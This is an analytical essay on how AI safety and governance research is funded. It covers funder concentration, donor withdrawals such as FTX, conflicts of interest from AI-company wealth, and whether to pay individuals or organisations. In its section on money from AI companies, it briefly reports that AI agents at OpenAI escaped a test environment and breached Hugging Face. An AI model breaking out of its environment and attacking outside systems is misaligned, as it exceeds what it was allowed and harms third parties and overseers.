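There is little public evidence on how governance researchers in Africa, Asia and Latin America support themselves. Most of it is single cases, such as Cecil Abungu's grants from Coefficient Giving or the Manifund grant for an AI governance exchange focused on China. These cases can't show how many people in those regions wanted to do this work but found no funder able to pay them.

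A foreign funder can also support a local training organisation, as Coefficient Giving has done with the Initiative for Longtermism in Africa, where Abungu worked during his doctorate. The funder then has to check only one recipient, however many researchers the organisation helps.

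## Reliance on a few funders

A researcher who has sorted out tax, visas and a fiscal sponsor can still lose their income when one donor changes plans. By the 2026 estimates for 13 funders, Coefficient Giving supplies 54% of the money for AI safety, compared with 72% in 2025. A standard way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share, add up the squares and divide one by the total:

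N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₃²)

The result, N, is the number of equal-sized funders that would make funding just as concentrated. N was about 1.8 in 2025 and is about 3.0 in 2026. The field now depends less on its largest donor, but its 13 funders still spread the risk only about as well as three equal ones would.

The money open to general applications also comes from fewer people than the list of funders suggests. Tallinn and Moskovitz are paying for the whole of SFF's main 2026 round. The launch post for Lightcone Commons also listed about $10 million from Tallinn and $5 million from Moskovitz for its first round, according to Manifund. If those tentative amounts held, the two men supplied

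34.1 + 29.0 + 10 + 5 = $78.1 million

or 55% of the $142 million. This leaves out Coefficient Giving's grant to BlueDot, which is largely Moskovitz's money too.

Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of leaving the field in a given year. The field then loses an average of 10% of its money a year, whether it has one donor or ten equal ones. But the chance of losing at least half the money in one year is 10% with a single donor and about one in 600 with ten who decide independently. A researcher who loses a grant can usually try other funders, but if half the field's money disappears at once, that researcher has to compete with everyone else who lost a grant.

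Some evaluators also work for several funders. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025 and were on Lightcone Commons' list of evaluators in 2026. Scott Alexander, who runs ACX Grants, is also on that list, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* says he would help evaluate SFF's grants. He may therefore assess an applicant he finds unconvincing for all three funders. The overlap does less harm in the two programmes that use the S-Process, where one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough, but it still makes a second application less independent of the first.

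### When a donor leaves

The founders of the crypto exchange FTX launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. They planned to give at least $100 million that year for work on long-term risks such as AI and pandemics, and by September the fund had committed about $160 million. It also gave more than 100 people their own budgets to make grants, which helped it reach individuals its staff didn't know.

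The staff resigned on 10 November, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. The bankruptcy estate could also ask grantees to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds, later agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, the total it had received from FTX sources in 2022.

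Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost grants to apply to it, but it also paused most new commitments on long-term risks and said it would have to raise its bar for grants, partly because a fall in Meta's share price had shrunk Moskovitz's fortune. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar the same month.

The second shock was much smaller and was not caused by a shortage of money. In June 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, announced that it would stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5% of Open Philanthropy's yearly grants. These areas reportedly included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates and the question of whether digital minds could be conscious. Moskovitz explained online that, besides the money, each area took up his attention and hurt his reputation.

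A 5% cut is minor for the funder, but a grantee in one of those areas could lose most of its income. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, lost Good Ventures' support around this time and asked the public for $3 million in November 2024. Work on digital minds found other backers, including Macroscopic, which funds AI welfare, and Longview, which has run a private fund for the subject. A withdrawal need not be permanent, as Moskovitz is now a donor on Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone Infrastructure runs, but a researcher living on savings would have struggled to wait two years for him to return.

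In 2025, Apart Research had to appeal to the public for money at short notice. Apart runs short research competitions and helps participants turn their results into papers. It relied mainly on Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF for general running costs. Its work is mostly technical, but many governance nonprofits have the same kind of budget.

Apart had been confident of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund because it had done better than planned with its previous one. The fund manager who handled the application ranked it second among those they were reviewing, but the fund was short of money and turned Apart down because the request was too large. Open Philanthropy gave less than Apart had hoped. Apart had meanwhile expanded by up to 50% over the previous year's budget, assuming its income would keep growing.

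Apart had many other funders, including several that had given between $90,000 and $400,000 for general support. It said that money for specific research projects was fairly easy to find, but a grant for one project can't legally or practically pay for everything else an organisation does. Apart therefore still depended on three of its many funders. Individuals responded to the appeal by donating on its website and on Manifund.

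Replacing a large funder with donors from outside the field is slow. Apart estimated that new donors usually take two years to win over, and noted that large nonprofits elsewhere employ whole teams for this. It also found AI safety funders quicker and more helpful than big foundations such as Ford, which it said could take a year to respond and give no feedback. An organisation with six months of reserves or a person with three months of savings can't wait for a rejection before starting that search.

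### Recommended grants that SFF didn't carry out

Promised funding can also fall through when the donor has plenty of money. SFF's 2026 round far exceeded its forecast, but some applicants whom its evaluators had recommended received nothing.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the rounds, explained this on 9 September, 20 weeks after applications closed. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote that the process had created confusion and uncertainty, "backlash from some Evaluators" and delays in grant decisions. SFC said it didn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI.

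The first of these rules is easy to follow, but the second is much harder for governance researchers to apply to their own work, because a public campaign for strict limits on AI will look inflammatory to some readers and honest to others. An applicant who wrote a proposal in April couldn't have known how SFC would judge such a campaign in September. The evaluators' side of the dispute seems to be public mainly through Ashkie's reference to a backlash, so it is hard to tell whether they objected to the rule, to particular decisions or to how late the decisions came.

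SFC also asked a panel of nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms people disagreed on, and to give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. Four of the nine have been publicly named: the Center for AI Safety, CHAI (a research centre at Berkeley), FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC says the panel had no decision-making power, and that its own earlier messages were wrong to say the panel could approve or veto grants. Even a non-binding opinion creates a conflict of interest if the organisation giving it competes with the applicant for donors or influence.

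On 3 October, three days after publishing its recommendations, SFF withdrew the one for the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It said it had learned of public statements he had made that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the donors would not pay the rest of the grant. The total for the round fell by about $1.4 million, or roughly 2%, in the first half of October, and SFF warned that more details might change.

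Donors are entitled to decide whom they support, and most recipients were unaffected. But an SFF recommendation is a less reliable sign of funding than a conditional approval from Coefficient Giving, which almost always leads to a grant. Someone planning to quit their job because of a recommendation should wait until the money arrives.

Lightcone Commons also tells donors that they can join and leave at any time without committing money in advance. This makes it easier to attract new donors, but it means nobody can promise a researcher that the next round will be as large.

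### Money from AI companies

A direct grant from an AI company creates the clearest conflict of interest. Someone studying the company's safety policies might soften a criticism for fear that the grant won't be renewed, or choose another subject without being told to.

Philanthropic funding can make researchers less dependent on the companies they study. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, and three of their researchers spent six days on its premises. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends this arrangement, arguing that governments move too slowly, that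 their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that "you don't necessarily want [the labs] regulating themselves."

That grant came mostly from a Facebook fortune, but much of the next money will come from shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion for all causes. Chen defines an AI crash as a fall of about 80% in the leading companies' value or revenue within two years. After a fall of that size in their value, the same 10% would come to

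$370 billion × 0.2 × 0.1 = $7.4 billion

TNW points out that the budget for auditing AI companies would then shrink just when the case for audits was growing. One person who commented on Chen's questions was less worried, because safety funding might be worth much less if AI had stalled. Who is right depends on what caused the crash. If AI stopped improving, there would be less to govern. If a government shut down one company in favour of a rival, or investors lost patience while capabilities kept rising, researchers would lose their funding and the risks would remain.

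The older donors have ties to these companies too. Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, naming Tallinn as the lead investor. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy includes Schmidt Sciences, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. The announcement doesn't show what any of them still owns, or that the investments have affected a grant. But a researcher who avoids company money may still be funded by a company's early investors.

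Funders have tried two safeguards. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. It also says that no single donor dominates the fund. The rule about which money to refuse is clear to outsiders, but other funders are unlikely to copy it because it excludes the largest new source of money.

Coefficient Giving has a policy of donating its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund reports that the foundation expects these donations to total hundreds of millions of dollars by late 2027. Coefficient Giving still has some interest in the companies' success, because a rise in the shares would bring more money to a cause it supports. It wants the foundation to do well and allocated $1 billion to global health charities this year. This incentive is much weaker than keeping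 the profits would be, but the policy doesn't cover the donors' private investments.

Neither safeguard applies when companies pay nonprofits directly. Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows at nonprofits, or $150,000 per fellow. A small policy institute with one of these fellows might hesitate to publish a harsh report on Anthropic, even if nobody at the company would have objected.

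### Whether the funding source affects the research

The recent evidence consists mostly of individual opinions and cases. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises a programme run by the Laude Institute, which the technology entrepreneur Andy Konwinski founded. The US National Science Foundation is contributing $17.25 million to the programme, alongside money from the technology industry. A committee gives eight teams $250,000 each, and after six months they compete for $10 million in further funding. Bak-Coleman argues that the topics favour research the industry prefers, such as research on retraining workers.

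The example is weak evidence, because trade unions and governments also want research on retraining. A stronger test would be to look for topics missing from the list, such as whether companies that replace workers should pay more tax, and to compare the list with the topics of similar programmes that have no industry money.

There is more direct testimony about research done inside companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. A former researcher there also said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its harms. This testimony is a good reason to want independent research, but it doesn't show that grants have the same effect,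 since grantmakers rarely edit papers before publication.

Grants probably affect topics more than conclusions. *Lightcone Commons*, one evaluator's account of Lightcone Commons' first round, breaks down about $5 million that donors allocated on that evaluator's advice. Policy received 53%, work on forecasting and public reasoning 26%, advocacy 17% and AI safety research 4%. The evaluator preferred policy groups that could make it possible to slow AI down, did not push for an immediate pause, and had the respect of Republicans or the attention of AI companies. An equally good group that called for an immediate pause would have done worse with this evaluator, though another might have funded it.

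Suppose researchers with grants from a certain donor nearly always favoured licensing AI developers. The donor might have changed the researchers' views, or might have picked people who already held those views. Finding out which would require comparing the researchers' writing before and after the grant, or comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed one. The difference matters to the individual researcher, because only someone whose views the donor changed has given up a conclusion. An official reading all the published work would get a one-sided picture either way.

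### A closed circle

Transformer argues that AI safety has its own funders, training programmes and forums outside universities. Many of its donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. These donors also fund fellowships such as MATS. Researchers publish on LessWrong or a related forum that does not grant membership solely for working on alignment professionally. Many also live and socialise with their funders or with employees of the companies they study.

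The concern is that a small group can mistake its shared assumptions for facts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability research "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics complain that newcomers to that subject rediscover existing methods. Other critics compare research on whether AI systems scheme against people to studies of language in apes 50 years ago, when researchers saw what they hoped to see.

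These examples are all technical. Governance research has more contact with outsiders, because a proposed law has to withstand scrutiny from lawyers, officials and politicians outside the LessWrong community. But they usually see the proposal after a funder has chosen the question and the researcher.

The Lightcone Commons evaluator reports, unusually, that around $2 million of their $5.2 million (38%) went to people they were close to or recipients with whom they had another clear conflict of interest. These included a former partner's research group and a forecasting organisation where the evaluator works very part-time. The evaluator didn't recommend their own company and told the donors about the conflicts, so the donors could take them into account. Some donors removed grants from the evaluator's list. Outsiders are less able to check the results because several recipients, mainly in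 policy, asked to remain private.

Favouring friends isn't necessarily corrupt. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. An evaluator with 30 hours to spend on hundreds of applications has the same problem. The Lightcone evaluator advises applicants to say who knows and respects their project, but a lawyer in Nairobi or Lima may find that the hardest part of applying. Such a person may benefit more from a fellowship's introductions than from its stipend.

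People in the field reply that they built their own institutions because nobody else would pay for the work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics considered it "very fringe" until quite recently, and Transformer reports that American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. Speed is another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time when new models appear constantly. The field also tolerates some criticism of itself, since Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer.

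This reply is a better account of how the field became insular than a reason for it to stay that way. Applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years, and universities, governments and the foundations in Humanity AI now all pay for work on AI's risks. Funders could bring in outside reviewers for each round, publish conflicts of interest along with the grants, and reserve some money for applicants no evaluator has met. Researchers can do less, because most of the newer money goes to institutions, and those without an employer have very few places to apply outside the circle.

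## Paying individuals or building organisations

Some funders want to give more small grants to people who work alone. Others would rather pay for new organisations that hire researchers, and much of the newest money is going to these organisations.

### The case for paying people directly

A grant to one person can start quickly, because nobody has to register a charity or hire staff first. In October 2023, a Manifund regrantor gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. The grant let Long spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded a research group, Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million, according to Manifund.

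EA Funds argues that people who can't get a grant in time may start a PhD or take a secure job where they do less good. It also expects many of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have thought to ask for. For example, a lawyer who spots a gap in insurance law can propose a study of it before any institute takes up the subject.

A small grant is also a cheap way to find out whether someone is good at the work. At $140,000 a year, $25,000 pays for about two months of work. If the results are poor, the funder can stop funding them, which is much harder to do with an institute that has five employees.

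Grants can also free people from other work. The newsletter ChinaTalk was running part-time on $35,000 a year when two regrantors gave it a total of $38,000. The money let its founder do less paid consulting. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff.

Manifund picked these cases to raise money, so they aren't typical. In both, the person Manifund funded went on to build an organisation. Another of its examples, Joseph Bloom, received $25,000 for six months of independent technical research and now works at the British AI Security Institute. Even a funder that believes in paying individuals often judges its success by what they do after they stop working alone.

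### The case for organisations

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) called independent research a temporary solution for a small subset of people. In his experience, almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk of working independently, and many people worked better in a team. He also thought women were less willing than men to work this way, but had only anecdotal evidence. Hobbhahn had just founded Apollo Research and admitted that he was biased. He was writing mainly about technical work, but lawyers doing governance research face equally long gaps between grants.

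An institute can keep paying a researcher while a funder considers the next grant, and can follow a bill through several years of negotiation. It can also give a newcomer a supervisor who knows which questions officials need answered.

In governance, the biggest advantage of working in an organisation may be access to officials. One ACX grantee planned to teach forecasting to EU policymakers, but the original project failed. The grantee then joined a think tank to pursue the same idea, and had been running workshops for policymakers for two months when Astral Codex Ten published *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. This is only one case, but officials are probably more likely to accept an invitation from a think tank than from a stranger.

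Large grants also cost much less to evaluate per dollar granted. Suppose one application in five succeeds and a grantmaker's time costs $70 an hour. The hours below are illustrative.

| | $10,000 grant | $1 million grant |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the successful application | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| Time on four rejected applications | 8 hours | 40 hours |
| Total cost | $1,260 | $9,800 |
| Share of the grant | 12.6% | 1.0% |

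The grantmaker would have to handle all five applications in under an hour and a half to get the cost of the small grant down to 1%.

Some of this saving just moves work from the funder to the organisation, which has to choose people too. If an organisation with $1 million hires five researchers and spends 100 hours on each search, that adds $35,000 and brings the total to about 4.5% of the grant, still around a third of the figure for the small grant.

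Real funders have kept costs down by vetting applicants less. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) reports $875,150 in grants to 21 recipients. The managers spent about 80 hours on that round, which at $70 an hour comes to 0.6% of the money granted. Oliver Habryka, then one of the managers, estimated that properly vetting the applicants they didn't know would have taken another 250 to 500 hours. That would have raised the cost to 2.6–4.6%, which seems affordable, but the managers were volunteers with other jobs. They turned down some good plans because they had no time to assess the people proposing them.

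### How past grantees did

For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere checked what had become of the grants from that round and the one before it. He searched Google and two online forums for each grantee's work, at least two years after the grant. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and judged the other 23 mostly on his own.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
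|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received about 40% of the money. If all six grants with little information had also succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Sempere himself put the success rate at 30–40%, which he found disappointing, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

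Some of those six may well have succeeded. When Sempere followed up on a few grantees with little online presence, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. A similar search would probably underrate governance researchers, who may write memos that only a few officials see.

Sempere told a reader that individuals had done better than organisations, though there were few organisations to compare. People who had already done similar work did much better than those who hadn't. The grants ranged from videos about AI alignment to a community centre in Moscow, so the success rate is a poor guide to governance research.

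Scott Alexander reviewed two rounds of ACX Grants, which had cost about $3 million, and found that people with strong credentials who worked in conventional ways usually did better than people with promising ideas and small startups. Advocacy organisations impressed him most. He credits one of them, Good Ancestors, with getting the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety. Good writers also tended to succeed, though Alexander, a blogger, called this finding self-serving.

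Alexander's evidence came largely from the grantees' own updates, and some grantees sent none. He also suspected that lobbyists are better than scientists at sounding successful, and that politicians are good at making visitors feel heard without changing any policy.

These two reviews count successes, but both funders expected a few grants to produce most of the value. A fund with a 10% success rate could still do better than one with a 74% success rate if its successful grants were valuable enough.

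### What the reviews can't show

Neither review compares grantees with similar people who got no money. Let a be the share of grantees who produce useful work, and b the share who would have produced it anyway. The grants then caused

a − b

of the successes. Sempere's figures put a somewhere between 48% and 74%, and nobody has measured b.

This matters most for the people who look like the safest choices. Sempere suggested that people often work on something unpaid, show they can do it, and are paid later. Such grantees have a high a, but they may also have a high b, because they were already doing the work without a grant. Funding a newcomer who fails more often could still be a better use of the money.

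A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested asking rejected applicants whether they had made progress without the grant. Such a survey would be cheap, but funders reject people for good reasons, so the rejected group would be weaker than the funded group from the start. A partial lottery would give a fair comparison.

A study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who produce useful work. The Long-Term Future Fund listed only about 25 governance grants in 16 months, so several funders would have to pool their data.

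The same problem applies to organisations. A successful institute may have hired people who would have done equally good work elsewhere, and failed institutes rarely publish an account of what went wrong.

### Whether organisations are scarcer than money

The Transformative AI Fund's launch post argues for new organisations on the grounds that "what's scarce is organizations." AI companies' owners and employees may soon have a lot of money to give away, and organisations can turn large sums into salaries and projects.

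Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, makes a similar argument in *AI safety undervalues founders*. Applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8 times a year, while the number of researchers in the field was growing 1.25 times a year. If both rates continued, the number of applicants per researcher would triple in three years. Kidd concludes that the field lacks founders and training programmes. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he is a founder.

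His figures show that more people want to enter the field, but not how many of them would do good work. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* agreed that more people should start organisations but found the arguments weak. They pointed out that the most obvious examples of AI safety founders are those of OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought the best organisations came from people who also wrote a lot and understood the problems well. If that is right, paying people to research and write for a few years may be one of the better ways to produce founders.

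Money for small grants is also still scarce. Even when a field has billions of dollars on the way, it can lack the $25,000 to pay someone this month. The Transformative AI Fund says it could spend several times the amount it started with.

### How much AI money might arrive

The expectation of a flood of money comes largely from Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. She reached her total of $370 billion by adding up three sources, using the companies' values in May 2026:

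OpenAI Foundation: 26% × $850 billion ≈ $220 billion

Anthropic's seven founders: 13% × $900 billion × 80% ≈ $90 billion

Anthropic's employees ≈ $60 billion

The 80% is the founders' pledge. For the employees, Ransohoff started from an outside estimate of $20–40 billion, made when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that estimate to a $900 billion valuation would give $51–103 billion, so her $60 billion is near the low end.

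Ten percent of the total each year is $37 billion, the bottom of Ransohoff's range. To get the top, she doubles the companies' values and raises the rate to 15%. That comes to $111 billion, which she rounds to $100 billion. These are amounts the donors might want to give. She warns that actual giving could be much lower, partly because donors may not find enough projects they like.

The 10% figure is the weakest assumption. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, says in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that wealthy people have historically given about 1–1.5% a year. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes 1.2%, which would produce only $4.4 billion. Two advisers to technology donors write in Fortune (2026) that follow-through on the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promised to give away most of their wealth, "looks underwhelming".

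These donors may be faster because, as Reich points out, people who believe advanced AI is only years away should want to spend their money before it arrives. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger thinks 10% is reasonable but stresses that the range of possible outcomes is very wide. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to give $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than 0.5% of the value of its stake. It may be starting slowly because much of its wealth is in shares.

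Employees may also put their money in donor-advised funds, which have no minimum yearly payout. Berger says these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replies that, despite this average, some accounts pay out nothing for years.

The forecast covers every cause, including global health. The 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. Doubling that would take 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion, but 42% of the lower forecast of $4.4 billion. If the lower forecast is right, the new donors probably won't transform AI governance funding unless they care far more about AI than about any other cause.

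Even if the money comes, spending it may not require new organisations. Geneva Global argues that the charity sector has too many startups and too little money for expanding work that has already succeeded. In Fortune (2026), a technology entrepreneur and the head of a job-training charity argue that existing nonprofits can use money on this scale. Both are writing about charity in general, which has far more established organisations to expand than AI governance does.

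### Paying people to start organisations

Funders are already acting on the forecast. Besides Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, the clearest example in governance is GovAI's Entrepreneur-in-Residence post. It pays a salary for 12 months, and partner funders add about $150,000 to test and develop an idea. In Washington, the package is typically worth $230,000–$330,000 before benefits, which would have paid for five to eight average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund.

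Applicants send a short form and then a pitch of up to two pages. GovAI contacts referees, holds one or two interviews and aims to decide within six weeks of the first conversation. It takes no stake in what the person builds, and it accepts that some people will decide not to go ahead.

GovAI's suggested projects include an organisation that writes draft standards for AI companies and one that places technical experts in governments outside the United States. Such organisations would employ people who do governance research, but the founder would spend much of the year raising money and recruiting. GovAI also accepts ambitious projects inside existing organisations, which may suit a researcher better.

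Manifund has moved further from research with Surplus, a three-month programme for software startups meant to benefit the public. Surplus had raised $1.5 million for its first group of founders when Manifund announced the final days for applications. In the same announcement, Manifund described a programme through which the AI researcher Leo Gao gives $10,000 grants for unusual ideas. Gao launched it the day he asked Manifund for help with the paperwork, and by the time of the announcement he had made ten grants, mostly for technical work.

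### Who should decide on small grants

EA Funds wants full-time staff to make grant decisions. It points to its own Animal Welfare Fund, which raised much more money after its head became full-time and hired a team. Staff who see thousands of applications can also learn which kinds of project tend to fail. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* gives some support to this position. It found that the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants and a good basic process, but was slow and recorded too little of its reasoning, mostly because it lacked the capacity to handle so many applications. The evaluation didn't examine what grantees had achieved.

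Manifund prefers part-time regrantors. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed. Manifund can also add regrantors more easily than a foundation can hire and manage staff. It asks donors for 5% towards its costs. A regrantor who knows the applicant might need only an hour to decide. At $70 an hour, that is 0.7% of a $10,000 grant, but there is little saving when the regrantor doesn't know the applicant.

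The former managers of the Long-Term Future Fund relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work the fund supported. The manager who announced the fund's closure doubts that "evaluator hours" are the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks it matters more that people in the field notice important ideas that others have underrated, and that full-time grantmaking leaves too little time to develop that insight.

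This disagrees with EA Funds less than it seems to, because the same manager says small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff. Time clearly limits some small programmes, such as ACX Grants. Insight probably matters more when a funder is choosing which fields to enter, but an applicant seeking $10,000 for a paper on AI liability mostly needs someone to read the proposal carefully and reply within a month.

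### What this means for people who want to stay independent

If funders put more money into individual grants, someone with published work could use a series of grants to fund several years of research on topics they choose. They would still need savings to cover the gaps between grants. A newcomer would more likely get a few months of funding to prove themselves, and the funder might then encourage them to join or start an organisation.

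If most of the money goes to organisations, there will be more full-time research jobs but not many more full-time independent researchers. Some institutes let staff choose their topics, so a person who mainly wants intellectual freedom could do well there. Someone who can't move, or whose subject no institute wants, would have to start an organisation and manage it.

Who makes the funding decisions also matters. A researcher with no contacts has the best chance with full-time staff who read every application. A well-connected researcher can get money faster from a regrantor. Reviewers who are working researchers may be better at recognising an unusual idea in their own subject, but governance applicants need some of those reviewers to be lawyers or policy specialists.

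Hobbhahn suggests a middle option, in which two to five people work together on independent funding for about half a year before deciding whether to form an organisation. He proposes that funders offer these groups $100,000–$300,000 per person for a year, including equipment and office costs. Two governance researchers on the lowest amount would each have a colleague and a year's income, and their combined budget of $200,000 would be large enough for a fiscal sponsor such as Convergence Analysis to take them on.
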